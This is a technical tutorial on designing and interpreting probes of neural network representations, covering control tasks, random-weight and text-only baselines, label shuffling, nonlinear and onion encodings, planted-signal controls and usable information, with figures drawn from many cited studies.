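Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a control task for part-of-speech tagging by randomly assigning each distinct word one of the 45 tags. The word kept that tag wherever it appeared, so "dog" might be labelled a past-tense verb in every sentence. They drew the tags with roughly their real frequencies so that neither task had an easier mix of labels. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict the random tags.

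Grammar is no help on this task. The probe has to identify each word and remember its tag, and it can only guess for words that never appeared in training. The best accuracy to expect is therefore the share of test tokens whose words did appear, plus chance on the rest. Selectivity compares the two tasks:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

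Hewitt and Liang mainly probed the first contextual layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model whose vector for a word depends on the rest of the sentence.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

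All four probes score almost the same on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units memorised enough random tags to get 92.8% of them right, so it could have scored well on the real tags by memorising them too. This doesn't prove that it did, but it makes the probe's 97.3% accuracy on the real tags poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe memorised a lot, so linear probes are not always too simple to learn a task themselves.

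The probes also made different mistakes. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the hidden-layer probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often tagged it correctly. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the hidden-layer probe combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was part of a name. This is a guess based on reading through errors, but it shows how a probe might draw a distinction that the representation doesn't make.

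Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. As the table shows, it slightly lowered the selectivity of the hidden-layer probe. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also helped on the part-of-speech task, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of separate words.

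Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for finding each word's grammatical parent, the word it depends on in the sentence. They randomly assigned each word one of three parents: itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last word. The one-hidden-layer probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with a single matrix, had a selectivity of 6.6, and here dropout did help, raising it to 16.7. (Their text gives 16.7 as the default, but their table gives 6.6.) The most accurate probes on this task still had hidden layers, even after tuning for selectivity, so always choosing the most selective probe could miss information.

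Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of layers. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Earlier studies had taken such gaps in accuracy to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words may instead be easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the original word vectors. Their data don't settle which layer represents parts of speech better.

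### What the control score measures

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested whether control accuracy depends only on the probe. It might seem to, since no network could have learned random tags in advance. If so, control accuracy should stay the same when the probe reads a different network. They compared the trained small version of GPT-2, an early language model, with a copy whose weights they had reset at random.

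They used a linear probe, a probe with hidden units, and a method without a separate probe. The last method places a sequence of trained vectors before the input so that the model's own next-token prediction gives the label.

| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags (%) | Trained GPT-2, random tags (%) | Random GPT-2, real tags (%) | Random GPT-2, random tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
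| Hidden-layer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy fell for every method when the network was random, so it depends on the representation as well as the probe. The two tests also give conflicting results for prompting. It has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained network, at 19.8, but on the random network it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that prompting learns very little by itself.

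The objection is correct, so a probe's selectivity on one network can't be assumed to hold on another. The objection matters less for comparisons on a single representation, because both scores come from the same vectors and control accuracy estimates how well the probe can do by identifying words and remembering their labels. If control accuracy is close to the real score, the probe may have earned the real score the same way. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers even relies on control accuracy varying with the representation, since they use it to judge how easily a probe can identify words in each layer.

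But high selectivity doesn't show that the network computed the property. Suppose a layer holds 20 input bits unchanged, and a probe receives those bits and all 190 products of two bits. With only 211 weights, the probe can't memorise random labels for 100,000 different inputs, so it scores close to 50% on the control task. Yet it scores 100% on the exclusive or of any two bits, because the probe itself computes the exclusive or. Detecting this requires varying the decoder class or using a measure such as description length, which also counts the probe's complexity.

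A control task also needs to assign its random labels to items that appear in both the training and test data. If every statement in a test of truthfulness is new, any probe will score about 50% on random labels for whole statements, however well it memorises. You could instead give each city or person a random label and use it for every statement about them.

### Probe a network with random weights

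The random copy of GPT-2 is a useful baseline. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a probe's accuracy on it comes from the input, the architecture and the probe. If the probe is no more accurate on the trained network, its accuracy isn't evidence that training produced the information.

It matters which weights you randomise. Hewitt and Liang's baseline kept ELMo's word vectors and randomised only the layers that add context. A linear probe scored 96.3% on it, just below the 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2's weights, and their probes scored below 50%. The datasets and probes also differed, but a baseline that keeps good word vectors is clearly harder to beat. Comparing against it tests whether the contextual layers learned anything useful, while comparing against a fully randomised network tests the whole network.

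Selectivity is 31.4 for ELMo's second layer and 20.6 for the untrained one, which suggests that the second layer learned more about parts of speech than the 0.3-point gap in accuracy might imply. The probe of the second layer gets almost the same accuracy from vectors in which words are harder to identify, so it probably relies more on something the layer learned.

A large gain over a random network doesn't have to come from the target property. Training GPT-2 raised the hidden-layer probe's accuracy by 46 points on real tags and by 24 points on random tags. The gain on random tags can't come from grammar, so training must have made the words easier to identify, which would help with real tags too. Readers can see this when a study reports accuracy on both kinds of tags for both the trained and the random network.

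Ray Choudhury and Kalra instead removed the test items that a probe could have memorised. They compared BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, with randomly initialised copies. In 11 of the 17 datasets, accuracy fell further for the random copies than for the trained models. When the task was to divide sentences into phrases, for example, a hidden-layer probe lost 10% of its accuracy on BERT and 32% on random BERT. So trained and random networks sometimes get similar scores because a probe on either can get many of the test items right by lookup.

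### See how much the text gives away

A network with random weights still passes on information about its input, so probing one doesn't show whether some crude feature of the text predicts the label. To test that, you can train a classifier directly on the text, using only which words occur and how often. If this bag-of-words classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the network represents anything more than word counts.

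Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, ran this check on a dataset used to study whether language models can tell when they are being tested. Its 400 prompts are labelled as tests or ordinary use. A bag-of-words classifier with 725 features separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for prompt length alone. The test prompts are multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, so words such as "choices" and "write" distinguish the two groups. Noël doesn't claim that the published probes use these words. But a probe that only detected multiple-choice questions would also score highly, so a high score on this dataset is weak evidence that a model represents whether it is being tested.

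The same problem affects probes that look for benchmark contamination, which is when a model has seen test questions during training. These probes try to separate questions the model may have seen from questions it hasn't. If the unseen questions are newer, a probe can succeed by noticing differences in topic and style. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, therefore built a control classifier from everything he could measure about the surface of the text. It receives the average of the input word vectors, the frequencies of short character sequences, and simple counts such as length and the share of digits. It also receives the probabilities that a second model, one that should not have seen the questions, assigns to the text. The excess separability at layer $\ell$ is the probe's accuracy minus the control's:

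$$\Delta_\ell = \text{accuracy of the probe at layer } \ell - \text{accuracy of the surface control}$$

Braun found that this correction can produce false alarms. He simulated activations for a model with no contamination and tested whether the largest excess across the layers was significant. With 96 control features, the test wrongly reported contamination 3% of the time. With 400 features the rate was 53%, and with 1,200 it was 99%. The additional features made the control harder to fit on a limited number of examples, so its accuracy fell from 65% to 57% and the apparent excess grew.

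Braun's solution is to test how accuracy changes from layer to layer. He gives the layers weights $w_\ell$ that add up to zero, so the control's accuracy, which is the same for every layer, cancels out:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell \Delta_\ell = \sum_\ell w_\ell \times \text{accuracy at layer } \ell$$

Surface differences can also become easier or harder to read in deeper layers. To correct for this, he splits the unseen questions into two groups that differ on some surface feature, trains probes to separate them, and subtracts the resulting pattern across layers. This worked in simulations, but on real models the correction varied more between random splits than the test statistic did under shuffled labels. Including that uncertainty raised the p-value of one apparently significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and he reports no contamination in any of the models he tested. Subtracting a baseline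 adds the baseline's error to the result, so a study should estimate that error too.

### Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole analysis

Shuffling the labels across individual examples tests the analysis itself. It leaves nothing to learn, so a probe should score at chance on held-out data. If it doesn't, Braun suspects a leak, usually in how the analysis scales the activations or splits the data. A control task is different because each word keeps its random label, so a probe can learn the labels and apply them to new sentences.

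The shuffled analysis has to repeat every choice made in the real one, including the choice of layer. The published scores that Noël examined measure how far a direction's AUROC lies above or below 0.5 at the best layer. Taking the highest of many chance results usually gives a score well above zero, even for a meaningless direction. When Noël rebuilt the directions with shuffled labels and scored them in the same way, they reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, the published score was 0.190, while the shuffled directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt format.

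### Hold out whole families of examples

Many probing datasets come from templates. If a researcher writes a story and produces fifty versions of it with different names, a random split puts some versions in the training set and others in the test set. The probe can then classify the test versions by recognising the story. A group-wise split keeps all versions of a story, template or topic in the same set, so the probe is tested on a kind of example it wasn't trained on.

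In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed five models for factors that affect how much people blame someone who causes harm in a story, such as whether the act was intentional. Their constructed stories fell into eight types, and they trained each probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. They also trained separate probes for the Chinese and English versions, so that a story's translation couldn't appear in the test set. The probes beat a shuffled-label control in all five models. At most layers of the three larger models, they also beat a classifier trained on the text of the stories. But Yu and colleagues used random splits for stories based on real online posts, and their main plots pool both kinds of story, so those plots can't show how well the probes did on new types alone.

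The wording of prompts can matter as much as their subject. Noël built directions from 36 pairs of wordings. Within each pair, the prompts differed only in whether they told the model that it was being tested or that it was in ordinary use. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between a direction's score and the model's size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wording. Splitting the data by task would not have revealed this. A claim about models in general needs to be tested with several wordings, including some not used to build the probe.

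Holding out families is not enough when the positive and negative examples come from different sources, because the probe can learn to recognise the source, and that cue still works on a new family. Mendi and Bent (2026) ran into this problem in *Why2Speak*. They studied Qwen3-8B, an open language model, as it read conversations and decided whether to speak or stay silent. They wanted to know whether the model's activations contained the decision before it wrote out its reasoning. The examples that called for speaking came from scripted scenarios, such as one in which the group accepts a false claim, while many of the silent examples came from ordinary background dialogue. A probe could therefore appear to predict the decision by distinguishing scripted scenarios from background dialogue.

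Mendi and Bent repeated the analysis within individual families of scenarios, where the wording and structure are much more alike. Before the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.664, while a classifier given only the words of the conversation scored 0.631. The difference is about as large as the variation in either score, so there is little sign that the model had already decided. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976.

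That last score needs a different baseline. By then the model had written out its reasoning, which might state or strongly imply the decision, so the probe may be getting the decision from that text. The word classifier received only the conversation, so it can't rule this out. The baseline has to receive everything the network had processed by that point, including its own output. Yu and colleagues' text classifier has the same limitation, because it received only the story, while their probes used activations from after the model had reasoned.

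The result before reasoning also depends on the kind of input. These tests used three-line contexts, but Mendi and Bent did find a modest signal beyond the text in complete conversations. A probe trained on the short contexts performed near chance on the complete conversations.

### Account for unequal classes

Only about 13% of the examples in *Why2Speak* call for speaking, so a probe that always predicts silence is right 87% of the time. Accuracy can also make a useful probe look worthless. If 130 of 1,000 moments call for speaking, a probe that catches 100 of them and wrongly flags 150 of the 870 silent moments has an accuracy of 82%, lower than that of always predicting silence. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class, is 80% for this probe and 50% for constant silence. AUROC also avoids the problem because it depends only on how the probe ranks the examples, and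 Mendi and Bent use it as their main measure.

Li and colleagues found an extreme case in a test of whether two phrases refer to the same thing. With the random GPT-2, all three of their methods scored exactly 78.33%, the share of the more common answer. With the trained GPT-2, the linear probe scored 81.2%, only about three points better than giving that answer every time.

The share of a probe's flags that are correct depends on how common the positive cases are, so neither balanced accuracy nor AUROC measures it. In the example with 1,000 moments, 100 of the probe's 250 flags are correct. If only 13 of the 1,000 moments called for speaking and the probe's accuracy on each class stayed the same, about 10 of its 180 flags would be correct.

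## Check whether the probe was too weak to find the answer

A probe can score badly even when collisions are rare and the property is present. The researcher may have read the wrong layer, collected too few examples or penalised large weights too heavily. Or the network may store the property in a form the probe can't decode, such as a product, distance, angle or magnitude. The first three problems are the easiest to check, so it makes sense to start with them.

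### Layer, sample size and penalty

A null result applies only to the layers and token positions that were probed. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) gave the open language model Llama 2-7b the titles and creators of songs, films and books, and predicted the works' release dates from the model's activations. The predictions improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, so a probe of only the first few layers would have missed much of the information about release dates available in later ones.

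A linear probe also needs enough examples to find the right direction. Suppose a representation has 4,096 coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The property shifts the vector by a distance of 2 along some direction when it holds, and by 2 the opposite way when it doesn't. A decoder that knew this direction would be right 97.7% of the time. A simple probe that estimates the direction from the average of each class, using $n$ training examples, has an accuracy of about

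$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{4 + 4096/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 72% with 100 examples, 92% with 1,000 and 97% with 10,000. Weaker signals suffer more. If the shift is 0.5 instead of 2, the ideal decoder scores 69%, but the probe with 1,000 examples scores only 55%, which is easy to mistake for nothing.

If the held-out score is still rising as training examples are added, the probe hasn't reached its limit. Modell estimates that his method may need tens of thousands of examples for the largest models. For smaller datasets, he suggests first reducing the activations to their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. This can lower the probe's accuracy if the property causes little of the variation. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* describes a synthetic test that transferred probes between two representations through principal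 components. Adding 56 dimensions of irrelevant variation reduced their balanced accuracy from 0.996 to 0.573.

A penalty on large weights can hide a property that the network stores at a small scale. Suppose one coordinate is +0.01 when the property holds and −0.01 when it doesn't. A logistic probe trained with a penalty of 0.01 times the squared weight ends up with a weight of about 0.25 and gives the right answer a probability of 0.5006. Its loss is almost exactly one bit, the same as if the coordinate carried no information. Its accuracy would still be 100% if there were no other coordinates, but in a real vector their noise would outweigh such a small contribution. Rescaling each coordinate to the same variance helps only if the property has its own coordinate, so it is safer to try a range of penalties, down to almost zero.

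Comparing the probe's training and held-out scores can help explain why it failed. A high training score with a low held-out score suggests that the probe had too few examples for its size. If both scores are low, the regularization penalty may be too strong or the decoder class too simple.

### Othello: the labels were wrong

The best-known misleading null result comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones and flip any of the opponent's stones they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of the squares played in each game, without showing it the board or the rules. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained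 without games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. They used linear and two-layer nonlinear probes on networks trained on random games, networks trained on championship games, and untrained networks. The table gives the range of error rates across the eight layers.

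| Network | Linear probe, error (%) | Nonlinear probe, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7–28.9 | 25.4–26.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6–24.3 | 9.4–12.8 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4–23.1 | 1.7–11.3 |

The nonlinear probe did well only with the trained network, so it wasn't just computing the board from the list of moves. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it didn't do so in a simple linear form. They also edited the activations until the nonlinear probe's output was a board with one stone changed, and reported that such edits could control the network's predicted moves.

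Always guessing "empty" is wrong 47% of the time, so about 47% of the squares hold a stone. A probe that identified every occupied square correctly but assigned colours at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, which is close to the error rates of the linear probes on the trained networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes these linear probes as performing close to random. They probably identified occupied squares quite well and were close to random only on the colour of the stones.

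Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network does represent the board linearly when stones are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", where "mine" means the player about to move. Lee and colleagues report that this change of target cut the linear probes' error rate from 25–38% to about 1%. Nanda and colleagues could also steer the network's predictions by adding and subtracting the vectors their probes had found.

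Both results were correct. A linear probe can read whose stone it is, but to find the colour, a probe must combine that with whose turn it is. This is an exclusive or, like the one in the three-bit network, and Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe could compute it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which stones are yours and which are your opponent's, so "mine" and "yours" are the more natural terms for this network.

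A linear probe may therefore fail because of how the label is defined. In this case, training separate colour probes on Black's turns and White's turns would have revealed the problem. "Mine" and "black" mean the same thing when Black is to move and opposite things when White is to move, so both probes should succeed, with roughly opposite weights. The same check works for other properties if the data is split by whatever the network might represent them relative to, such as the speaker, the position in the text or the previous item.

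Relabelling gives the probe no extra information, because the probe still receives only the activations. But a researcher who tries fifty relabellings may find one that works by luck, so they should test that one on new data and on a network with random weights.

### Products and distances across tokens

A property can also depend on two tokens together, in which case a probe that reads one token at a time cannot detect it. For example, subject-verb agreement depends on the grammatical number of both words. If singular is coded as +1 and plural as −1, the subject and verb agree when the product of their values is +1.

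*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* describes a test of this in Pythia, a family of small open language models. The researchers trained 30 linear probes for properties of single words, then combined their scores for a subject and a verb into a list of 60 numbers. Across three model sizes, a linear probe of these numbers detected subject-verb agreement with an AUROC of 0.733–0.755. A probe that multiplies two linear scores and adds a linear term reached 0.901–0.955.

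Making the probe more flexible didn't improve the results further. A full quadratic probe, which can use every product of two of the 60 scores, reached 0.819–0.872 on new examples, compared with at least 0.995 in training. It has 1,891 coefficients, while the probe with a single product has fewer than 200. For a raw state of 4,096 coordinates, a full quadratic probe would need 8.4 million. A nonlinear probe can therefore miss a property that a smaller nonlinear probe would find, because it has too little training data.

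The subjects and verbs in this test came from different sentences, so Pythia had never processed the two words together. The probe itself computed whether they agreed, using the grammatical number of each word. The results show that Pythia's representations contain the number of each word and that a linear probe can't combine the two to detect agreement. They don't show that Pythia compares subjects with verbs.

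Distances need products too. Grammarians often draw a sentence as a tree whose links join each word to its grammatical parent, and measure the distance between two words by the number of links between them. A linear function of two word vectors can't compute such a distance. If it gives zero whenever a word is paired with itself, it must change sign when you swap the two words, whereas a distance stays the same. Structural probes, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, instead learn a matrix $B$ and compute a squared distance:

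$$d(h_i, h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of the two words, and training adjusts $B$ to make the squared distances match the numbers of links. Squaring the distances makes an exact match possible. If each link in the tree has its own unit vector, at right angles to all the others, each word can be placed at the sum of the vectors for the links between it and the top of the tree. The difference between two words' positions is then made up of the vectors for the links on the path between them. By Pythagoras' theorem, each of these links adds 1 to the squared distance, so the squared distance equals the number of links.

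Even a quadratic probe can be too weak. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* includes a puzzle in which points around a circle alternate between two labels. With $2N$ points, a polynomial probe needs degree $N$ to separate the labels. For every $N$ from 2 to 8, a probe of degree $N-1$ stayed at chance and couldn't fit even its training points.

### Onion representations

Small recurrent networks can store information in a form that both linear probes and ordinary nonlinear probes miss. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time, updating a single state vector at each step. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network, to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. When the input ends, all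 the information the network has kept about the sequence is in its state vector. Networks with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers all repeated at least 95% of sequences without error.

The researchers first expected each position to have its own linear subspace. They tested this by learning a rotation of the state and assigning each rotated coordinate to at most one position. If the assignment is right, replacing one position's coordinates with those from another input should change only that position's token in the output. This worked 91% of the time when the state had 512 numbers and 100% with 1,024, but only 18% with 256. Subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens worked 97% of the time with 256 numbers, so there too the first hypothesis was wrong about what the subspaces represented. With 64 numbers, neither version worked more than 1% of the time.

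The smallest networks turned out to store position as magnitude. A token has the same direction wherever it appears, but later tokens have smaller vectors. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because the network recovers the tokens by peeling off one layer after another. A toy version with a single number shows how this works. Let each of three items be +1 or −1, and store

$$h = x_1 + 0.4\,x_2 + 0.16\,x_3$$

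The sequence +1, −1, +1 gives $h = 0.76$. The sign is positive, so the first item is +1. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, so the second item is −1. Adding back 0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third is +1. Every sequence has a different value of $h$, but a threshold on $h$ gets the second item right at most 75% of the time and the third at most 62.5%. Decoding one item at a time also works for longer sequences as long as the shrinking factor is below one half, because then the contributions of all later items add up to less than that of the current one.

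Csordás and colleagues checked this with probes and an intervention. To change a stored token, they subtracted a learned vector for the old token and added one for the new token, scaling both according to the token's position. The original network then produced its output from the edited state. As a control, they trained networks of the same size that didn't receive their own previous outputs while repeating the sequence. These networks couldn't remove tokens from their state one at a time, so they had to store the sequence differently. The table shows the accuracy for states of 64 numbers.

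| Test | Normal network (%) | Network without feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1 | 89 |
| Two-layer nonlinear probe | 4 | 95 |
| Onion probe | 97 | 96 |
| Replacing linear subspaces for pairs of tokens | 1 | 95 |
| Onion intervention | 87 | 41 |

The right-hand column shows that the linear methods can find a sequence in a state of this size when the network stores it linearly, so their failures in the normal network weren't caused by a bug, a small sample or a bad penalty. The onion intervention also depended on the shrinking scale, and its accuracy fell to 21% when the researchers fixed the parameters that control that scale.

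The intervention also worked 94% of the time in networks whose state has 1,024 numbers, which have a separate linear subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses onions. Csordás and colleagues suggest that its scaling is flexible enough to imitate the way those networks write tokens into their state. For the small networks, the evidence is that the intervention worked and the linear methods failed.

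The two-layer probe's 4% accuracy also shows that a probe with a hidden layer can still miss information. The network's own decoding stage gets 97% of the sequences right from the same state, so the state must contain the information. Whenever a network has to answer from a single state, its accuracy is a lower bound on what a decoder can recover from that state.

### How common are nonlinear encodings in language models?

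The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which covers every feature a network uses, from a weak version, which covers some. Onion representations refute the strong version for small GRUs. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn onion representations too, since large models have to fit an enormous number of features into a limited state, but they didn't test this.

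Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the transformer architecture favours linear encodings. Attention moves information between tokens through linear maps, and another linear map turns the final state into scores for the next token. They prove that any feature read through a linear map must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. The proof assumes that a linear map can recover the feature, so it doesn't rule out features that a linear map can't recover. Transformer layers also contain small nonlinear networks that read the same states and can combine several directions.

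In their own experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced the usual linear output with a nonlinear one. The network was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe of the same states that output used was right only about 20% of the time. When training started from some other random weights, the network arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded. So when the part of a network that reads an encoding is nonlinear, the encoding can be linear but doesn't have to be. Lee and colleagues note that two earlier theoretical arguments for linearity apply only to a model's last layer, although researchers often cite them when they probe the middle layers.

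The evidence also varies by feature. Lee and colleagues report that researchers studying the open language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B found linear representations of relations between words that often appear together, such as countries and capitals, but not of rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. Lee and colleagues also count 447 new papers in 2025 that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". In a substantial share of this literature, researchers assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools instead of testing it. Researchers who use only linear tools will mostly find linear features, so the number of successes isn't a fair measure of how common nonlinear encodings are.

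Most of the counterexamples that Lee and colleagues list in pretrained language models are circles and spirals. For example, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. Whether a linear probe can read the day from a circle depends on what the probe is trained to predict. If the seven days are evenly spaced, a linear classifier can pick out any one of them perfectly, but a linear regression that predicts the day as a number from 1 to 7 has an $R^2$ (the share of variance it explains) of only 0.66. The regression does worse because days 7 and 1 are neighbours on the circle but far apart as numbers. Predicting the sine and cosine of the angle instead avoids this problem.

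Curves can make more information available to a linear probe. If a model stored years along a straight line, a linear readout could only rise or fall with the year, so it couldn't be highest for the 1980s. If the model stores both $z$ and $z^2$, where $z$ is the year, a readout that peaks at any chosen year $z_0$ is linear in the two:

$$-(z - z_0)^2 = 2z_0 z - z^2 - z_0^2$$

Modell's method searches for such readouts. An ordinary regression fixes the target in advance, while his probe learns a smooth function $f$ of the target along with the weights $w$ and $b$ that predict it from the activations $x$. It minimises the sum of

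$$\left(f(z) - w \cdot x - b\right)^2$$

over the training examples, plus penalties on large weights and on wiggly functions. It also requires $f$ to have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise it could fit perfectly by making everything zero. It then looks for further functions uncorrelated with those it has found. Applied to 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020, it found functions that roughly separate the decades. For 17,381 places in the United States, it found functions that pick out many individual states, and the best of its functions was easier to predict than latitude or longitude.

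Modell also tested whether Llama uses the curve for time. He added vectors from different points on the curve to the activations at the last token of a work's title, then asked the model for the release year. This had some success in moving the answers towards the chosen year, especially at layers 8 and 14. The effect fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20, even though the best linear predictions of the date from that token stayed about as good in the later layers.

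Other studies from 2026 also found curved representations that affect a model's output. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving activations along curves for concepts such as temperature and colour changes a model's answers smoothly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a language model that uses curved representations of counts to determine where to break a line of text. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, recovered a map of the night sky from most of the roughly 100-billion-parameter models they examined, though the map was rough, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees at best.

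The disagreement is partly about what the hypothesis means. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* treats curves as outside it, while Modell considers them compatible with it, because a curve's shape determines which functions a linear probe can read. Modell's version is more useful for interpreting a null result, since it separates a circle, which a linear probe can read if given the right target, from an onion, which a linear probe can't read with any target. The 2026 studies provide many examples like the circle, but they don't show that large language models store much information in onions. A curve can still mislead a linear probe trained on a narrow range. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) notes that a property can be decodable locally even where the representation curves substantially, so a probe trained on the years 1980 to 1990 may fail on 1950.

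Claims of nonlinear encoding also need a higher standard of evidence. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) show that any one-to-one recoding of a system's variables gives another causal description that fits the system exactly. They warn that loose rules about which recodings count may lead people to find representations everywhere. A nonlinear encoding is more convincing if, as with the onions, it has a simple form and predicts what happens when you edit it.

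### Plant a known variable

A positive control shows whether a procedure would have found the property if it had been there. The simplest version uses the activations already saved for the study. Assign each input a random label $z$ of +1 or −1, and add a small signal to its vector:

$$h' = h + \varepsilon z u$$

Here $u$ is a random direction of length 1 and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the signal. The next step is to run the whole analysis with $z$ as the target, using the same number of examples, penalty and data split as before. Repeating this with smaller and smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a detection limit, the weakest signal that the procedure reliably finds. One way to judge whether that limit is good enough is to compare it with how far a known property, such as singular or plural, shifts the vectors at the same layer.

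The planted label should be distributed like the real one. If fifty versions of a story share a real label, they should also share a planted label, because fifty independent labels would make the control too easy. The proportion of positive and negative cases should also match.

You can plant other forms in the same way. For a product, you can draw two random signs $a$ and $b$, add them along separate directions, and make $ab$ the target. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports an equivalent test in a synthetic 64-dimensional space, where a linear probe had a balanced accuracy of 50.1% and a quadratic probe 100%. A linear probe should fail this control, which shows that a null result from a linear probe doesn't rule out information encoded as a product.

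A planted signal is cleaner than anything a network learns, and the network never computed it. Csordás and colleagues' networks without feedback are a stronger control because they learned to store the same sequences in a state of the same size. When training a comparison network is too expensive, testing the probe on a property that the model has been shown to use is a reasonable substitute.

### A checklist for a negative result

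1. Check that collisions are rare at the place you probed, or that the network answers correctly from that state alone.
2. Give the score for every layer and for each token position where the information could be.
3. Plot the held-out score against the number of examples, try penalties down to almost zero, and report the training scores.
4. Ask what the network needs to know for its own task, and restate the target in those terms. Split the data by anything the property might be relative to, and fit a probe to each part.
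5. For dates, angles and counts, try several functions of the target as well as the number itself.
6. Let the probe read several tokens at once, and include at least one small probe that can multiply or measure distances.
7. Run the same procedure on a planted variable and on a property that the network is known to represent, and report the weakest signal it found.
8. Limit the conclusion to what you tested. For example: "Linear probes trained on 5,000 examples did not recover the property from the last token at any layer, although the same procedure recovered a planted signal half as strong as grammatical number."

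## Compare several classes of decoder

A probe's score depends on both the representation and the functions the probe can learn. If a linear probe fails where a small network succeeds on the same vectors, the failure is better explained by the limits of linear probes than by a lack of information in the vectors. It therefore helps to train several classes of decoder on the same vectors, with the same labels and data split, and to report all the scores instead of only the best one.

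### Measure each class in bits

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that puts every decoder class on one scale. They call it V-information, after the letter they use for the class, and it is also known as usable information:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

Here $R$ is the representation and $T$ is the target property. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest expected log loss a decoder in the class $\mathcal{V}$ can reach without $R$ as input, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest with $R$ as input.

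Without the representation, the best log loss for predicting a balanced yes-or-no label is 1 bit. If the best linear probe lowers the loss to 0.95 bits and the best small network lowers it to 0.20, the representation holds 0.05 bits usable by linear probes and 0.80 bits usable by small networks. The linear probe typically gives the right answer a probability of 52% ($2^{-0.95}$), and the network gives it 87%.

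Xu and colleagues require each class to include decoders that don't use the representation, so usable information is never negative. Adding decoders to a class can lower both losses in the formula, so usable information can rise or fall. For classification, it can't fall if the smaller class can already predict the labels' overall frequencies, because both classes then have the same loss without the representation. If the class contains every possible decoder, usable information equals the ordinary mutual information $I(T;R)$. For linear regression with a fixed error variance, it equals the regression's $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of the target.

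Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, split a probe's loss in a way that shows what a profile measures:

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{misfit}$$

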